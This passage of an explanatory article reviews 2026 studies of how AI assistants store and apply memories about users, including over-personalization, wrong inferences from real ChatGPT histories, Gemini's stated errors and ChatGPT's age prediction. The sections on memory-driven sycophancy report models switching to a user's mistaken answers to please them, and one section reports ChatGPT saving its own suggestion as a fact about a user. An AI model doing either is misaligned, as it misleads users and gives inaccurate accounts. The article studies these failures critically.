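Real conversations are less clear-cut, because people often agree without saying so. The researchers also analyzed WildChat, a collection of real chats with ChatGPT. Users gave no sign of taking up 24.3% of the assistant's suggestions and implicitly accepted another 41.3%. In another test, agents responded to these two reactions in much the same way. The scenarios also concern standing arrangements, many of them about permission to act, so the study can't show how often an assistant makes similar mistakes about preferences, such as suggesting a Thai restaurant and then recording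 that the user likes Thai food.

### Good answers from a poor user model

A user may not be able to tell from an assistant's answers that it has the wrong idea about her. Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *MEMAUDIT* that answers can be almost perfect even when the assistant remembers nothing. They simulated 50 users, each with 31 hidden characteristics, including skills, past experiences and preferences about how an assistant should help. For every characteristic, they wrote a task that might bring it out without naming it. One user, for example, asked how to decide whether to pay off a loan early, and the conversation revealed how cautious the user was about money.

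After all 31 tasks, the researchers had one language model attempt to reconstruct the hidden characteristics from the assistant's memory and another grade each attempt from 0 to 1. To get the recovery score, they averaged the grades within each of five categories of characteristic, then averaged the five results so that every category counted equally. They calculated the score once using the whole memory and once using only the five entries that the assistant's own search returned.

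| Memory | Tasks completed | Recovery, whole memory | Recovery, top five entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 0 | – |
| Full transcripts | 99.9% | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| A-Mem (linked notes) | 99.9% | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Mem0 (extracted facts) | 99.9% | 0.61 | 0.47 |

A fourth memory program, Mem-T, scored 0.47 with the top five entries. Its complete memory was too long for the model that had to read it.

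The tasks didn't require memory, so finishing them didn't show that the assistant had a good user model. The same is true of many everyday requests. For example, an assistant can explain how to compare a loan's interest rate with a savings account's even if it is wrong about the user's job, family and health.

Most of the shortfall in a recovery score of 0.6 came from characteristics that were missing or that the reader couldn't piece together, so the score doesn't mean that 40% of the memory was false. With full transcripts, the reader recovered 982 of the 1,550 characteristics well. It failed on another 481 that the users had revealed, and the remaining 87 had never properly come up. The 481 failures can't be due to lost information, because the transcripts contained every word. The reader had to draw a conclusion about the user from scattered remarks, and this same step produces over-inferences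 when the remarks provide too little evidence.

Preferences about how the assistant should help were much easier to recover than past experiences. With the top five entries, preferences scored 0.72 to 0.74, probably because users often state them outright, while past experiences scored only 0.23 to 0.35. To get a past experience right, the memory had to include both what had happened and how it had affected the user, and the software often recorded the event but not its effect.

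## What happens when stored facts are applied in the wrong place

A user model can be correct and current and still make an assistant's answers worse. Several research groups published tests for this in 2026. Most of the tests cover over-personalization, and one covers the opposite failure, ignoring a fact that matters.

### How a true memory spoils an answer

Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, give the example of a user who likes music with a strong rhythm and asks an assistant for audio to help with sleep. The memory software looks for stored preferences that resemble the request, typically by turning each text into a list of numbers so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. Sleep audio and rhythmic music are both kinds of sound, so the search returns the preference. The software adds it to the request, and the language model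 recommends fast tracks.

Everything stored about the user is true. The search checked whether the preference and the request were about similar subjects, but that similarity is weak evidence that the preference should affect the answer. Fast music keeps most people awake, so the model could still have ignored the preference, but it treated it as part of the request.

### Requests written to provoke the problem

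In *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) tested how memory changes replies to 1,700 requests. They treated 20 speakers from the LoCoMo conversations as an assistant's users and had a language model summarize the speakers' interests. Another model then wrote requests meant to provoke three types of over-personalization.

| Type | Cases | Example of a request |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevance: bringing in unrelated personal details | 418 | A software engineer asks what to do with a visiting six-year-old nephew |
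| Sycophancy: agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy | 400 | An engineer at an electric-car company says the cars never cause emissions and asks if everyone should switch |
| Repetition: giving nearly the same answer to different questions | 882 | Someone who often talks about working from home asks several questions about productivity |

Scores ranged from 0 to 100, with higher scores for less over-personalization. GPT-4o mini scored 83.1 without memory, 56.0 with a simple search of past conversations, and 40.5 with the memory program MemU. Across all the models and memory programs, adding memory lowered the score by 26% to 61%. The effect was largest for questions unrelated to the user's interests, such as how two web protocols differ. GPT-4o mini's score on these questions fell from 99.9 to 38.0 with MemU.

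Hu and colleagues chose the requests in a way that exaggerates these drops. Annotators compared two replies to each candidate request, one written with memory and one without, and kept the request only if memory had made the reply worse. They kept 1,700 of 4,289 candidates, or 40%, so memory may often do no obvious harm even when a request is designed to cause trouble. The results are better evidence of which systems handle such requests badly than of how much memory harms replies in general.

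Hu and colleagues also looked for the cause. When a question had nothing to do with the user's earlier conversations, the memory programs still tended to return stored entries, up to five each, and most of these bore little resemblance to the question. Requiring a minimum similarity would remove many of them, but some irrelevant memories closely resemble the request. For example, the fact that a user plays basketball is irrelevant when they ask how a friend can recover from a muscle pulled while jogging. In cases like this, the entries MemU returned had an average similarity of about 80%.

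Language models give different weights, called attention, to different parts of the text they receive. After adjusting for length, the researchers found that models gave retrieved memories more than twice as much attention as the user's request. Attention is only a rough guide to what changes an answer, but the result suggests models don't use memories only as background.

### Knowing when to ignore a preference

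Feng, Gan and colleagues built a test called RPEval to measure whether models can identify which preferences matter. GPT-4.1 wrote everyday requests for 100 situations, such as planning a family trip, and invented preferences to go with them. Each preference has one of three labels. "Ignore" means the preference should not affect the answer. "Support" means it could improve the answer but isn't essential, like a taste for spicy food when the user wants a restaurant. "Dominate" means the assistant must follow it, like a vegetarian diet when the user asks for a recipe.

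People who judged the cases without seeing the labels correctly ignored irrelevant preferences 86% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 did so 38% of the time, GPT-4.1 28%, GPT-5 12% and Qwen2.5-7B 6%, despite instructions to consider whether each preference applied. GPT-4.1 recognized 96% of the preferences it had to follow, so its errors evidently came from using too many preferences rather than from misinterpreting the task. When a request came with several preferences, people judged all of them correctly 73% of the time, compared with 2% to 6% for the models.

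Feng, Gan and colleagues argue that more capable models are worse at ignoring preferences. Their results don't clearly support this, because the smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, did worst when there was only one preference to judge.

They also sorted bad replies into five types of error.

| Error | What the assistant does |
|---|---|
| Filter bubble | Suggests only things that match a preference, when general suggestions would also help |
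| Redundant information | Gives both general and personalized suggestions when the user needs only one kind |
| Under-personalization | Leaves out a preference that matters |
| Low feasibility | Suggests something impractical, such as fast music for sleep |
| Verbose generation | Repeats itself, for example by restating the preference |

Filter bubbles and redundant information were common. Under-personalization was rare, partly because of the test's design. In 691 of its 953 checked cases, the assistant should ignore a preference, so it can't under-personalize.

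### Inferring what the user meant

To reduce these errors, Feng, Gan and colleagues propose a method called RP-Reasoner, which looks for clues in how the user phrased the request. Someone who wanted fast music to fall asleep to would probably have said so. The method is based on Bayes' theorem:

P(intention | request, memory) ∝ P(request | intention, memory) × P(intention | memory)

A language model can't reliably supply these probabilities, so the method uses rankings instead:

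1. The model lists what the user might want. For the sleep request, this could be calming audio, a mixture of calming and rhythmic audio, or only rhythmic music.
2. For each possibility, it writes the request that a user who wanted this would probably type. It ranks the possibilities by how closely these imagined requests match the real one.
3. It ranks the possibilities again by how plausible they are for someone with these memories, without using the wording of the request.
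4. It adds the two ranks and chooses the possibility with the lowest total. If there is a tie, it picks one at random.
5. It writes a reply that fits the chosen intention.

A user who wanted rhythmic music would probably type something like "music with a strong beat to fall asleep to". The user didn't mention a beat in the real request, so calming audio comes first in step 2. If it also comes first in step 3, its total is 2, the lowest possible, and the assistant leaves the preference out.

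The researchers report that RP-Reasoner resolved nearly 80% of the bad cases they took from a large, unnamed commercial assistant. The table gives detailed results for these cases.

| Method | Requests with every memory handled correctly | Memories handled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 48.2% | 54.8% |
| Prompt with a reminder to check relevance | 12.6% | 24.1% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 34.2% | 49.7% |
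| RP-Reasoner | 73.4% | 83.4% |

The 80% figure overstates the method's benefit, because a plain prompt already handled about half of these cases correctly. RP-Reasoner added 25 percentage points for whole requests and 29 for individual memories. It did much worse on RPEval's own cases with several preferences, handling every preference correctly in only 24% of requests, though no other method in the comparison exceeded 7%.

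### Wrong factual answers

Personal history can also interfere with answers to questions that have only one right answer. For *When Personalization Misleads* (2026), Sun, Zhan and colleagues combined the chat histories of 500 users with 500 general-knowledge questions. They chose questions that resembled a user's past conversations but couldn't be answered from them. Three open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters then answered half of the questions with the user's history added in one of four ways.

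The models got only 9% to 40% of these factual questions right, and adding more history lowered the scores. The main results don't include scores without any history, but the researchers' proposed fix gives some idea of how well the models could score. It monitors a model's internal numbers for signs that the history is distorting an answer and removes the history's effect. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and method, this raised the factual score to between 75% and 86%. It also lowered scores on questions that did need the history by 1 to 10 percentage points.

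The instructions probably lowered the original scores by requiring the models to answer from the chat history or a summary of it, although neither contained the answers. A reply that the history didn't mention the subject would have followed the instructions but received no credit. A commercial assistant would normally be free to use its general knowledge.

A second experiment has a similar problem. Small models simulated students who learned the answers to 100 questions by talking to a larger model. Students whose teacher had a user's history did 10.5% worse on average than those whose teacher didn't. But the two teachers also had different instructions, which could explain the gap. Sun, Zhan and colleagues told the one without the history to be factual and explain things step by step to a beginner, and told the one with it to answer concisely from the history.

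### Different readings of the same emotion

Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Personalization Trap*, tested whether facts about a user change how a model interprets someone else's feelings. In one question, Kevin unexpectedly learns that he will be promoted, and the model has to choose what he most likely feels. The correct answer is joy. In the paper's illustration, the model answers pride when its memory describes a privileged user and relief when it describes a disadvantaged one, even though the user isn't Kevin.

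The researchers took their questions from an established psychological test and removed nine whose answers might reasonably depend on a person's background, which left 33. They wrote advantaged and disadvantaged versions of 30 user profiles and tested 15 models with and without the profiles. Adding a profile significantly changed the scores of 11 models, usually for the worse. The table shows the range of results.

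| Model | No profile | Advantaged user | Disadvantaged user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.9% | 80.1% | 77.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.8% | 81.6% | 76.6% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 84.8% | 64.9% | 62.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.7% | 69.0% | 68.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 63.6% | 69.9% | 69.5% |

Each question is worth 3 percentage points, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet got about four more questions wrong when it had a profile. Its scores for advantaged and disadvantaged users differed by less than one question. For most models, having any profile affected the score more than whether the user was advantaged or disadvantaged. DeepSeek-R1 was an exception, and Qwen2.5 7B did better with disadvantaged users. Only three of the 15 models lost more than ten percentage points with both types of profile. Newer models may behave differently.

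The researchers also asked three models for advice on emotional problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave significantly worse advice to women and non-binary users than to men, according to experts' rankings of the possible responses.

### More agreement with the user

If a user once argued for a mistaken idea, a memory that the user believes it is accurate but may lead the assistant to repeat the mistake. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Recalling Too Well* with 598 questions on science, medicine and morals. For each question, language models wrote a conversation in which a user expressed a misconception and an assistant replied. A model then answered the question using either the whole conversation or only what a memory program had saved from it.

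The researchers took the questions that a model answered correctly without any history and counted how often it switched to the user's wrong answer:

sycophancy rate = answers that switched to the user's error ÷ answers that were correct without history

The table gives the rates for GPT-5.2.

| What the model received | Science and medicine | Morals |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
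| Memories from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |
| Memories from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Memories from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an even greater increase on the moral questions, from 1.6% with the full conversation to 40.2% with Mem0. The moral questions had two possible answers, so GPT-5.2's 55.7% accuracy with Mem0 was little better than guessing. Memory had a much smaller effect on the science and medicine questions.

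Mem0 tended to save what the user said and leave out the assistant's correction. Whether the assistant had supported the user's moral view (43.7%) or challenged it (42.1%) made almost no difference, but the rate fell to 6.9% if the user admitted the mistake. When the user had been right, memories corrected 72% to 87% of the answers to moral questions that the model would otherwise have got wrong.

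The rate also depended on how the software presented the memories. Averaged across the moral tests, it fell from 31.2% to 20.0% when the same memories appeared as part of a chat. Some of these errors could be misunderstandings of the task, because a model may take a list of the user's moral views as a guide to the answer the user wants.

Bensal and colleagues replaced Mem0's separate notes with a short summary of what both sides of the conversation had said. This cut the sycophancy rate on moral questions from 41.0% to 12.8%, and accuracy on a separate memory test rose slightly, from 73.6% to 75.7%. Their version can't update old summaries, so it would probably work less well over months of use.

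### When an assistant ignores a fact that matters

An assistant that never used its memories would avoid all these errors, but it might recommend a dish with peanuts to someone with an allergy. *Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) tested how often assistants remember a preference but don't act on it. It gave 16 systems the chat histories of 50 invented people with 1,000 preferences between them. Each preference was stated outright in one version of the history, mentioned in passing in another, and only implied in a third.

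Each preference was tested twice. For a user with a pollen allergy, one test was a direct question about whether the user had any seasonal allergies. The other, in a separate session, was a request for a place and a packing list for a spring picnic. The system passed the picnic test if its reply took the allergy into account better than a reply from the same model without memory.

utilization rate = preferences remembered and acted on ÷ preferences remembered

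The best system, Claude 4.6 Sonnet with the complete history, acted on about two-thirds of the preferences it remembered. GPT-4o mini acted on only 16.3% with the complete history but 54.6% with Mem0, so Mem0 made useful facts easier for a model to apply, even though it also made sycophancy worse. Systems used preferences about health and therapy least often, even though they remembered the therapy ones particularly well.

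To find out why, the researchers examined 722 cases in which Mem0 had stored a preference but the reply did not follow it. Adding the original conversation to the request corrected 30.7% of the replies, so in these cases the search had failed to find the preference. Another 53.0% were corrected only when the request stated the preference directly, which means the model had not recognized it in the conversation. The remaining 16.2% did not follow the preference even when it was stated directly.

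When users had stated a preference outright, search failures were the most common cause, at 48.7%. This is probably because a search based on similarity can miss a note about a pollen allergy when the user asks for a picnic spot, since the request and the note don't look much alike. The same kind of search can also retrieve irrelevant facts, such as a user's taste in music when they ask about sleep.

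### Does fixing one problem make the other worse?

The simplest way to keep irrelevant memories out is to make the search stricter. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on *PersistBench* (2026), a set of test cases for long-term memory. Normally, facts from one part of the user's life affected an unrelated answer in 56.2% of the relevant cases, and the models failed to use a helpful memory in 23.3% of others. A strict similarity threshold reduced the first figure to 24.4% but raised the second to 71.3%.

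Hu and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they filtered or condensed memories before the model replied. The methods that reduced over-personalization most, improving scores by up to 20%, often lowered scores on a memory test, by as much as 8.5%. Methods that preserved memory performance improved over-personalization scores by at most 6.7%.

But the trade-off isn't always so steep. In *BenchPreS*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave models style preferences, such as a humorous tone or the nickname "Rambo", and asked them to write formal messages. One model opened a loan application with "Hey there, Financial Wizard!" The researchers counted how often each model used preferences that suited the message and how often it used ones that didn't, then repeated the test with an instruction to use only suitable preferences.

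| Model | Unsuitable preferences used | With the instruction | Suitable preferences used | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 12.8% | 88.7% | 84.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61.2% | 40.7% | 87.6% | 84.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 53.0% | 14.0% | 87.9% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.0% | 21.5% | 87.3% | 86.6% |

Gemini 3 Pro used far fewer unsuitable preferences and only slightly fewer suitable ones when given one added instruction. Even without that instruction, the four models used suitable preferences about equally often but differed greatly in how often they used unsuitable ones. A model can therefore be more selective without neglecting useful preferences.

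A similar reminder made results worse on the commercial assistant's bad cases. One likely reason for the difference is that Yoon and colleagues left out preferences whose suitability was debatable. Jokes clearly don't belong in a loan application, but it is harder to decide whether someone's taste in food matters when they plan a party.

### Sorting memories under headings

Hannoon and colleagues also tested a remedy that keeps all the memories but organizes them. Memory software often gives the model one long list. The researchers instead had a language model sort the entries under headings such as health, work and finance, then gave the whole sorted list to seven models. In one version, the sorting model could add its own headings, such as family.

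| Arrangement of memories | Unrelated facts affected the answer | Helpful memory not used |
|---|---|---|
| One list | 56.2% | 23.3% |
| Fixed headings | about 50% | 24.4% |
| Headings the model could add to | about 47% | 20.7% |
| Strict similarity search | 24.4% | 71.3% |

Flexible headings reduced the unwanted influence for every model, by 8.8 percentage points on average, but unrelated facts still affected nearly half the answers. The models also missed slightly fewer useful memories, although the difference was only two or three cases out of 100 for each model. Structured memory therefore seems to reduce unwanted influence without making models miss more useful memories.

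It had almost no effect on sycophancy, which fell from 96.5% to about 95%. The sycophancy cases are unusually hard because they pair open-ended questions with clearly false or extreme beliefs in memory. A heading also doesn't help much when a fact belongs to several parts of life, such as a pollen allergy that matters when someone plans a picnic. The histories were short, with at most 16 memories per request on average, while a real user may have hundreds.

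### Replies to people's own requests

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) comes closer to ordinary use. In the study, 87 people compared pairs of replies to requests they had previously made to ChatGPT. One reply in each pair used the person's own memories and the other didn't. The instructions for using memory varied.

| Instruction to the model | Preferred memory | Preferred no memory | About the same |
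|---|---|---|---|
| Use memory only if it clearly improves the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use memory where relevant | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use memory whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

People liked memory less when the model used it more freely, but even with the most cautious instruction they were almost evenly divided. Preferences also depended on the model. With the middle instruction, people preferred Claude Opus 5's replies with memory by 48.1% to 36.5%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's replies without it by 59.5% to 30.7%. When ten participants repeated some of their comparisons three days later, they chose the same side only 68% of the time.

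Language models that judged the same replies favored memory substantially more often than the participants did. Most of the other tests also used language models as judges, so they may have missed some replies that would annoy a real user.

This study can't show how often memory spoils an answer either. From each person's 100 recent requests, the researchers chose the 15 for which memory changed the reply most. The other tests used requests designed to cause trouble, or preferences chosen because they should affect the reply. Suppose an assistant misuses memory in half of all risky requests. It would spoil one answer in 200 if 1% of requests were risky, and one in ten if 20% were. To find the real rate, researchers would need to randomly sample people's everyday requests and ask those people to compare replies with and without memory.

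## Memories and inferences drawn from real conversations

Two 2026 studies examined real users' ChatGPT histories. One compared the notes ChatGPT had saved with what users had written, and the other asked users whether conclusions drawn from their chats were true.

### What ChatGPT saved about 65 people

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to a copy of the data a company holds about them. Dash and colleagues studied ChatGPT histories that 80 people had obtained under this right and donated. Each participant had used ChatGPT for at least 90 days and had at least 100 conversations. The files record each use of the "bio" tool, which saves memory notes, so the researchers could trace every note to the message that prompted it. They found 2,050 notes about 65 of the participants, an average of about 32 each.

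Users explicitly asked ChatGPT to save only 84 of the notes, or 4%, and it saved the other 96% without being asked. The true share of requested notes may be somewhat higher, because the researchers identified requests by searching for trigger phrases such as "remember" and "add to memory". The phrases they list are all in English, but 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in other languages. Even if the search missed several requests for each one it found, ChatGPT would still have saved most of the notes without a request.

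A user who types "remember that I'm vegetarian" chooses the fact to be saved and largely determines its wording. Without such a request, the model has to infer whether a remark is about the user and whether it will still matter next month, and it can get either wrong.

About half of the notes (52%) described a state of mind, and 73% of those recorded a desire, which includes preferences and goals. Almost any request in a chat can become a note that the user wants something. Some of these notes would fit nearly anyone, such as one that recorded a man's strong desire to make meaningful changes in his life.

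### How well the messages supported the notes

The researchers had a language model, GPT-4o, rate how well each user's history supported each note. The shares in the table are based on the fullest version of the history. For some of the examples, GPT-4o saw only the message that had prompted the note.

| Rating | Share of notes | What the user asked | What ChatGPT saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated or paraphrased | 77% | Help with questions to ask at the end of a job interview | The user is preparing for a job interview |
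| Logically inferred | 14% | Cheap meals that give more energy during the day | The user wants to improve his energy levels by adjusting his diet |
| Weakly supported | 5% | "Give me bands like Nirvana" | The user likes Nirvana |
| Unsupported | 4% | A cover letter, with a file attached | The user's name |

Two of the researchers checked 50 of the notes, and the judge agreed with them about 94% of the time.

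The two lowest ratings make up 9% of the notes, or about three for each person who had any. That is far below the 42% over-inference rate that MirageBench found in replies about invented users. A lower rate is to be expected, because these users had revealed much more than three facts.

Some of the poorly rated notes are probably true. The judge couldn't see uploaded files, so it marked the name in the cover-letter example as unsupported, although the name was probably in the attachment. Most people who ask for bands like Nirvana do like Nirvana, but the note is still an over-inference because someone making a playlist for a nephew would type the same words.

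Another weakly supported note came from a conversation in which a user wanted a more interesting job for an apparently fictional person. The user ruled out travel writer and photographer but didn't name a new job. ChatGPT saved that the person was now a creative director for a sustainable fashion brand. It had evidently stored its own idea as fact, much as the agents in an earlier test recorded suggestions that users had ignored.

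A note with a top rating may still not be worth keeping. One user mentioned reversing a change to a model of a political system, so that the Senate could no longer dissolve the House. ChatGPT saved this almost word for word, and the judge rated it as directly stated. But the user could have changed the model again the next day, making the note outdated.

A top rating also doesn't mean that a note is true. Nobody asked the 65 people to check the notes about them. If the woman planning the Lisbon trip had typed "I need step-free routes" without mentioning her mother's knee, a note that she needs step-free routes would have received the highest rating, even though her mother was the one who needed them.

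All these notes come from the older version of ChatGPT's memory, and the newer one may make different mistakes.

### What the 84% figure measures

Dash and colleagues report that 84% of the memories are directly grounded in what users wrote. This sounds as if 84% of the notes were right and 16% were wrong, but the figure is an average of how many words each note shares with the user's history:

overlap = words in the note that also appear in the history ÷ all words in the note

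Suppose a man writes "My sister is vegetarian" and ChatGPT saves "User is vegetarian". The note describes the wrong person, but two of its three words appear in his message, so the overlap is 67%. The missing word is "user". People rarely call themselves that, but ChatGPT often uses the word in its notes. If the history also includes an earlier note that begins with "User", the overlap rises to 100%.

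The researchers' history did include earlier notes. They calculated the overlap four times, adding more text each time.

| Text compared with the note | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| The message that prompted it | 47% |
| Plus the user's earlier messages in that conversation | 63% |
| Plus earlier memories from that conversation | 70% |
| Plus memories from all past conversations | 84% |

Adding almost any text would raise the overlap, because a longer text contains more words. But the last two steps, which added only notes that ChatGPT wrote, account for 21 of the 84 percentage points.

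As a result, one mistake can make the next look well supported. Say the nephew's playlist leads to the note "User likes Nirvana". A month later, the same woman asks about a concert film, and ChatGPT saves "User likes Nirvana and other rock bands". The second note shares several words with the first, so its overlap goes up, even though she has never said she likes Nirvana or other rock bands. Dash and colleagues also think earlier memories may influence what ChatGPT saves later, in which case mistakes would spread too.

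GPT-4o's ratings have the same weakness, since it was also given the earlier notes, but the effect seems small. Its average rating on the five-point scale was 4.11 when it was given only the user's messages from the same conversation and 4.25 when it was also given all the earlier notes. The 77% is therefore a better guide than the 84% to how closely the notes follow what people wrote.

### What users said about inferences from their chats

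Monteiro and colleagues asked people whether conclusions about them were true. They recruited 18 regular ChatGPT users in the United States, most of whom used a language model every day. Each person uploaded their chat history to the researchers' inference tool. On average, the tool processed 208 messages and produced 411 inferences per person, about two per message.

Nobody could rate 411 inferences in one session, so participants chose one that stood out to them in each of six categories: identity, psychological traits, interests, habits, relationships and goals. The tool then added the remaining inference it ranked as most sensitive in each category. One person had only one inference about relationships, so the total was 215 instead of 216. Participants rated their agreement with the statement "This inference is accurate about me/my life" from one to five.

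| Verdict | Inferences | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate (4 or 5) | 166 | 77.2% |
| Neutral (3) | 15 | 7.0% |
| Inaccurate (1 or 2) | 34 | 15.8% |

The study focuses more on a smaller group of 22 inferences (10.2%) that were both inaccurate and uncomfortable. The overall error rate is higher, because this group leaves out wrong inferences that people didn't mind.

Participants were uncomfortable with about 65% of the inaccurate inferences (22 of 34), compared with 9% of the accurate ones (15 of 166). The accurate inferences that made them uncomfortable tended to concern emotional subjects, gender identity or confidential work such as unpublished research. Participants also saw little value in the system having 23 of the 166 accurate inferences. One woman couldn't understand what use it had for information about how she plans things.

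Participants were fairly comfortable with the AI company using the inferences to improve later conversations, rating their comfort at 3.75 out of 5 on average. The average fell to 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside services that act on the user's behalf. The lower rating for advertisers is relevant to ChatGPT, where memories can now affect which ads a user sees.

The researchers built the tool themselves using OpenAI's models, so ChatGPT doesn't necessarily make the same mistakes. The tool read at most four messages from each conversation, taken from the beginning and the end, so it could have missed a user explaining halfway through that a question was for a friend.

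### Where the wrong inferences came from

Participants described several mistakes in enough detail to match them to the kinds of misgeneralization in the first section.

| Source of the inference | Mistake | Kind of misgeneralization |
|---|---|---|
| A job description that the user had pasted | Took a detail in the description as a fact about the applicant | Evidence about someone else |
| An account that two people shared | Attributed the other person's chats to the participant | Evidence about someone else |
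| Brainstorming for a class on acting for business | Listed acting as a personal interest | Temporary task treated as a lasting trait |
| A single request | Described it as a regular habit | Temporary task treated as a lasting trait |

The job description is a slightly unusual case because it describes someone the employer hopes to find rather than an actual person. An applicant may well have some of the qualities it lists, but pasting the text is no evidence of which ones.

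Shared accounts cause the same confusion as the family computer does in advertising, and knowing which account sent a message doesn't help. Like the search for flights to Lisbon, the class and the single request ended when the task was done. The participant whose request the tool treated as a habit wanted to be able to tell it, "I only asked you one time."

In all four cases, the tool treated text in a chat as if the participant were describing themselves. People use assistants to edit, summarize and practice, so much of what they type or paste isn't about them. Participants generally objected to the tool using such material to build a lasting profile of them.

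The study's description of the tool includes an example of a group average treated as a fact about one person, though the list does not. The tool might infer that a software engineer at Google earns $180,000 to $250,000, because large technology companies usually pay that much. The guess would be wrong for someone who works part-time. Monteiro and colleagues don't report how often each kind of error occurred, and 34 inaccurate inferences would be too few to show much about how common each kind is.

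### What Google says Gemini gets wrong

Google published its own list of mistakes when it introduced Personal Intelligence, the feature that lets Gemini use a person's email, photos and other data. The examples in the table come from *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026).

| What Gemini might do | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Plan a trip to Australia around coffee shops because the user likes them | Used a true fact in the wrong setting |
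| Suggest heavy metal concerts because the user bought tickets for a brother | Used evidence about someone else |
| Suggest an anniversary dinner with a former partner | Relied on an outdated fact |
| Recommend the next book in a series after the user returned the first | Assumed that a purchase was final |
| Suggest a steakhouse a week after the user said they don't usually eat steak | Overlooked a correction |

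Google calls the first problem "tunnel vision". It also warns that Gemini can mistake a mother for a grandmother or treat a future deadline as a past one.

Woodward gives another example in Google's announcement of the feature. Gemini might find hundreds of photos of a man at a golf course and conclude that he loves golf, when he goes there only because he loves his son. Facebook made a similar mistake when it listed Harry Potter as an interest of a user who had left a negative comment on a Harry Potter page.

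Some of these mistakes seem more like advertising errors than the mistakes in the ChatGPT studies do. Receipts and photos record what people did but often not why, whereas someone chatting with an assistant may mention that tickets they bought are for a brother. Connecting an assistant to more data can therefore give it more of the kind of evidence that misleads advertisers.

Google's list is good evidence that its testers saw these problems, but it gives no error rates, so readers can't tell which are common. The list dates from January 2026, and Google said it was working on the problems. Google advises users to correct Gemini in the chat, for example by telling it "I don't like golf". But a correction may not always last, since the steakhouse example comes from the same list.

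### Age prediction in ChatGPT

An inferred age can change what an assistant lets someone do. In January 2026, OpenAI began rolling out a system that estimates whether each ChatGPT account belongs to someone under 18. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), it uses the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, when the person is usually active and how use changes over time. The help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics the person discusses.

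The prediction can override a date of birth that the user has given. This makes sense because children can enter a false date, as some of the young adults in Google's advertising profiles may have done. But each signal is true only of teenagers in general, so a teacher who opened an account last month and asks about homework every afternoon could look a lot like a student.

Since August 2026, OpenAI has moved users it predicts are under 18 to ChatGPT for Teens, which limits violent and sexual content, romantic role play and material on extreme dieting, and shows no ads. The model also isn't supposed to call itself a friend or suggest that it has feelings, and it more often reminds users to take a break, as Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT for Teens*. When the system isn't confident about someone's age, OpenAI applies the stricter version, which protects more teenagers but also treats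 more adults as minors.

OpenAI's pages on age prediction give no error rate. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarized by The Decoder, the system misclassified minors as adults about 12% of the time, which is the best available figure. The same report says about 100 million minors use ChatGPT each week. If the 12% rate applied to all of them, the system would misclassify about 12 million. OpenAI says it keeps refining the system, so the rate may have changed.

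The 12% says nothing about the opposite mistake, treating an adult as a minor. Without that rate, nobody can work out how often a prediction of "under 18" is right. Suppose 10% of accounts belong to minors and the system catches 88% of them. If it also flags 3% of adults, the hit rate is:

(0.10 × 0.88) ÷ (0.10 × 0.88 + 0.90 × 0.03) = 0.088 ÷ 0.115 ≈ 77%

About one in four people in the teen version would then be an adult. If the system flagged 10% of adults, only 49% of the people in the teen version would be teens. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that adults have ended up in teen mode, but we can't tell from complaints how many.

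Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates technology for families, tested whether ChatGPT would recognize teenagers using adult accounts. Over a week, its testers sent about 1,000 messages from such accounts, with hints such as middle-school homework and locker combinations. No account switched to the teen version, even after testers wrote repeatedly that they were 13 (Fowler, 2026, *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*). In one reply, ChatGPT discussed what people are like at 13, but the account stayed in the adult category. The model writing the replies had used the stated age, while the system that sets the category evidently hadn't acted on it. One product can therefore produce two conflicting conclusions about the same person.

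The test doesn't provide an error rate either. The testers were posing as teenagers and may not have used ChatGPT at the times a teenager would, and a week is short for a system that uses patterns over time. OpenAI disputed the wider assessment and said the testing didn't reflect how its safeguards work, according to a TechCrunch report summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Media Rates ChatGPT for Teens an "Unacceptable Risk"* (2026).

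### How a misjudged adult can appeal

When a new prediction moves an adult's account to the teen version, OpenAI sends an email and shows a prompt in ChatGPT. The user can also see which category applies under Settings > Account > Age, but can't edit a date of birth there. To change the category, the user selects "Verify age" and goes to Persona, an outside company that checks ages.

Persona asks for a live selfie, a photo of a government ID, or both, depending on the country. OpenAI says Persona deletes these within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an age estimate. If Persona confirms the person is an adult, ChatGPT removes the restrictions and OpenAI stops predicting that user's age. People can also email OpenAI's privacy team to object to the use of their data for age prediction.

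In January, OpenAI promised that users whose age it had misjudged would always have a fast, simple way to confirm it. According to its later help page, however, adults can verify their age at any time if a new prediction has moved them out of the adult version, but others have to check whether the option is available to them. Some people see a "Verify age" button in the phone app that doesn't work for their account.

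The verification process corrects a guess by collecting better data, and TechRadar reports that frustrated users are concerned that this invades their privacy. Two people who found errors in their advertising profiles had a similar objection and left the errors uncorrected to avoid helping companies track them. But a wrong interest label does little harm to the person it describes, whereas an adult who refuses to verify has to live with the restrictions.

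### Why 77% and 27% can't be compared

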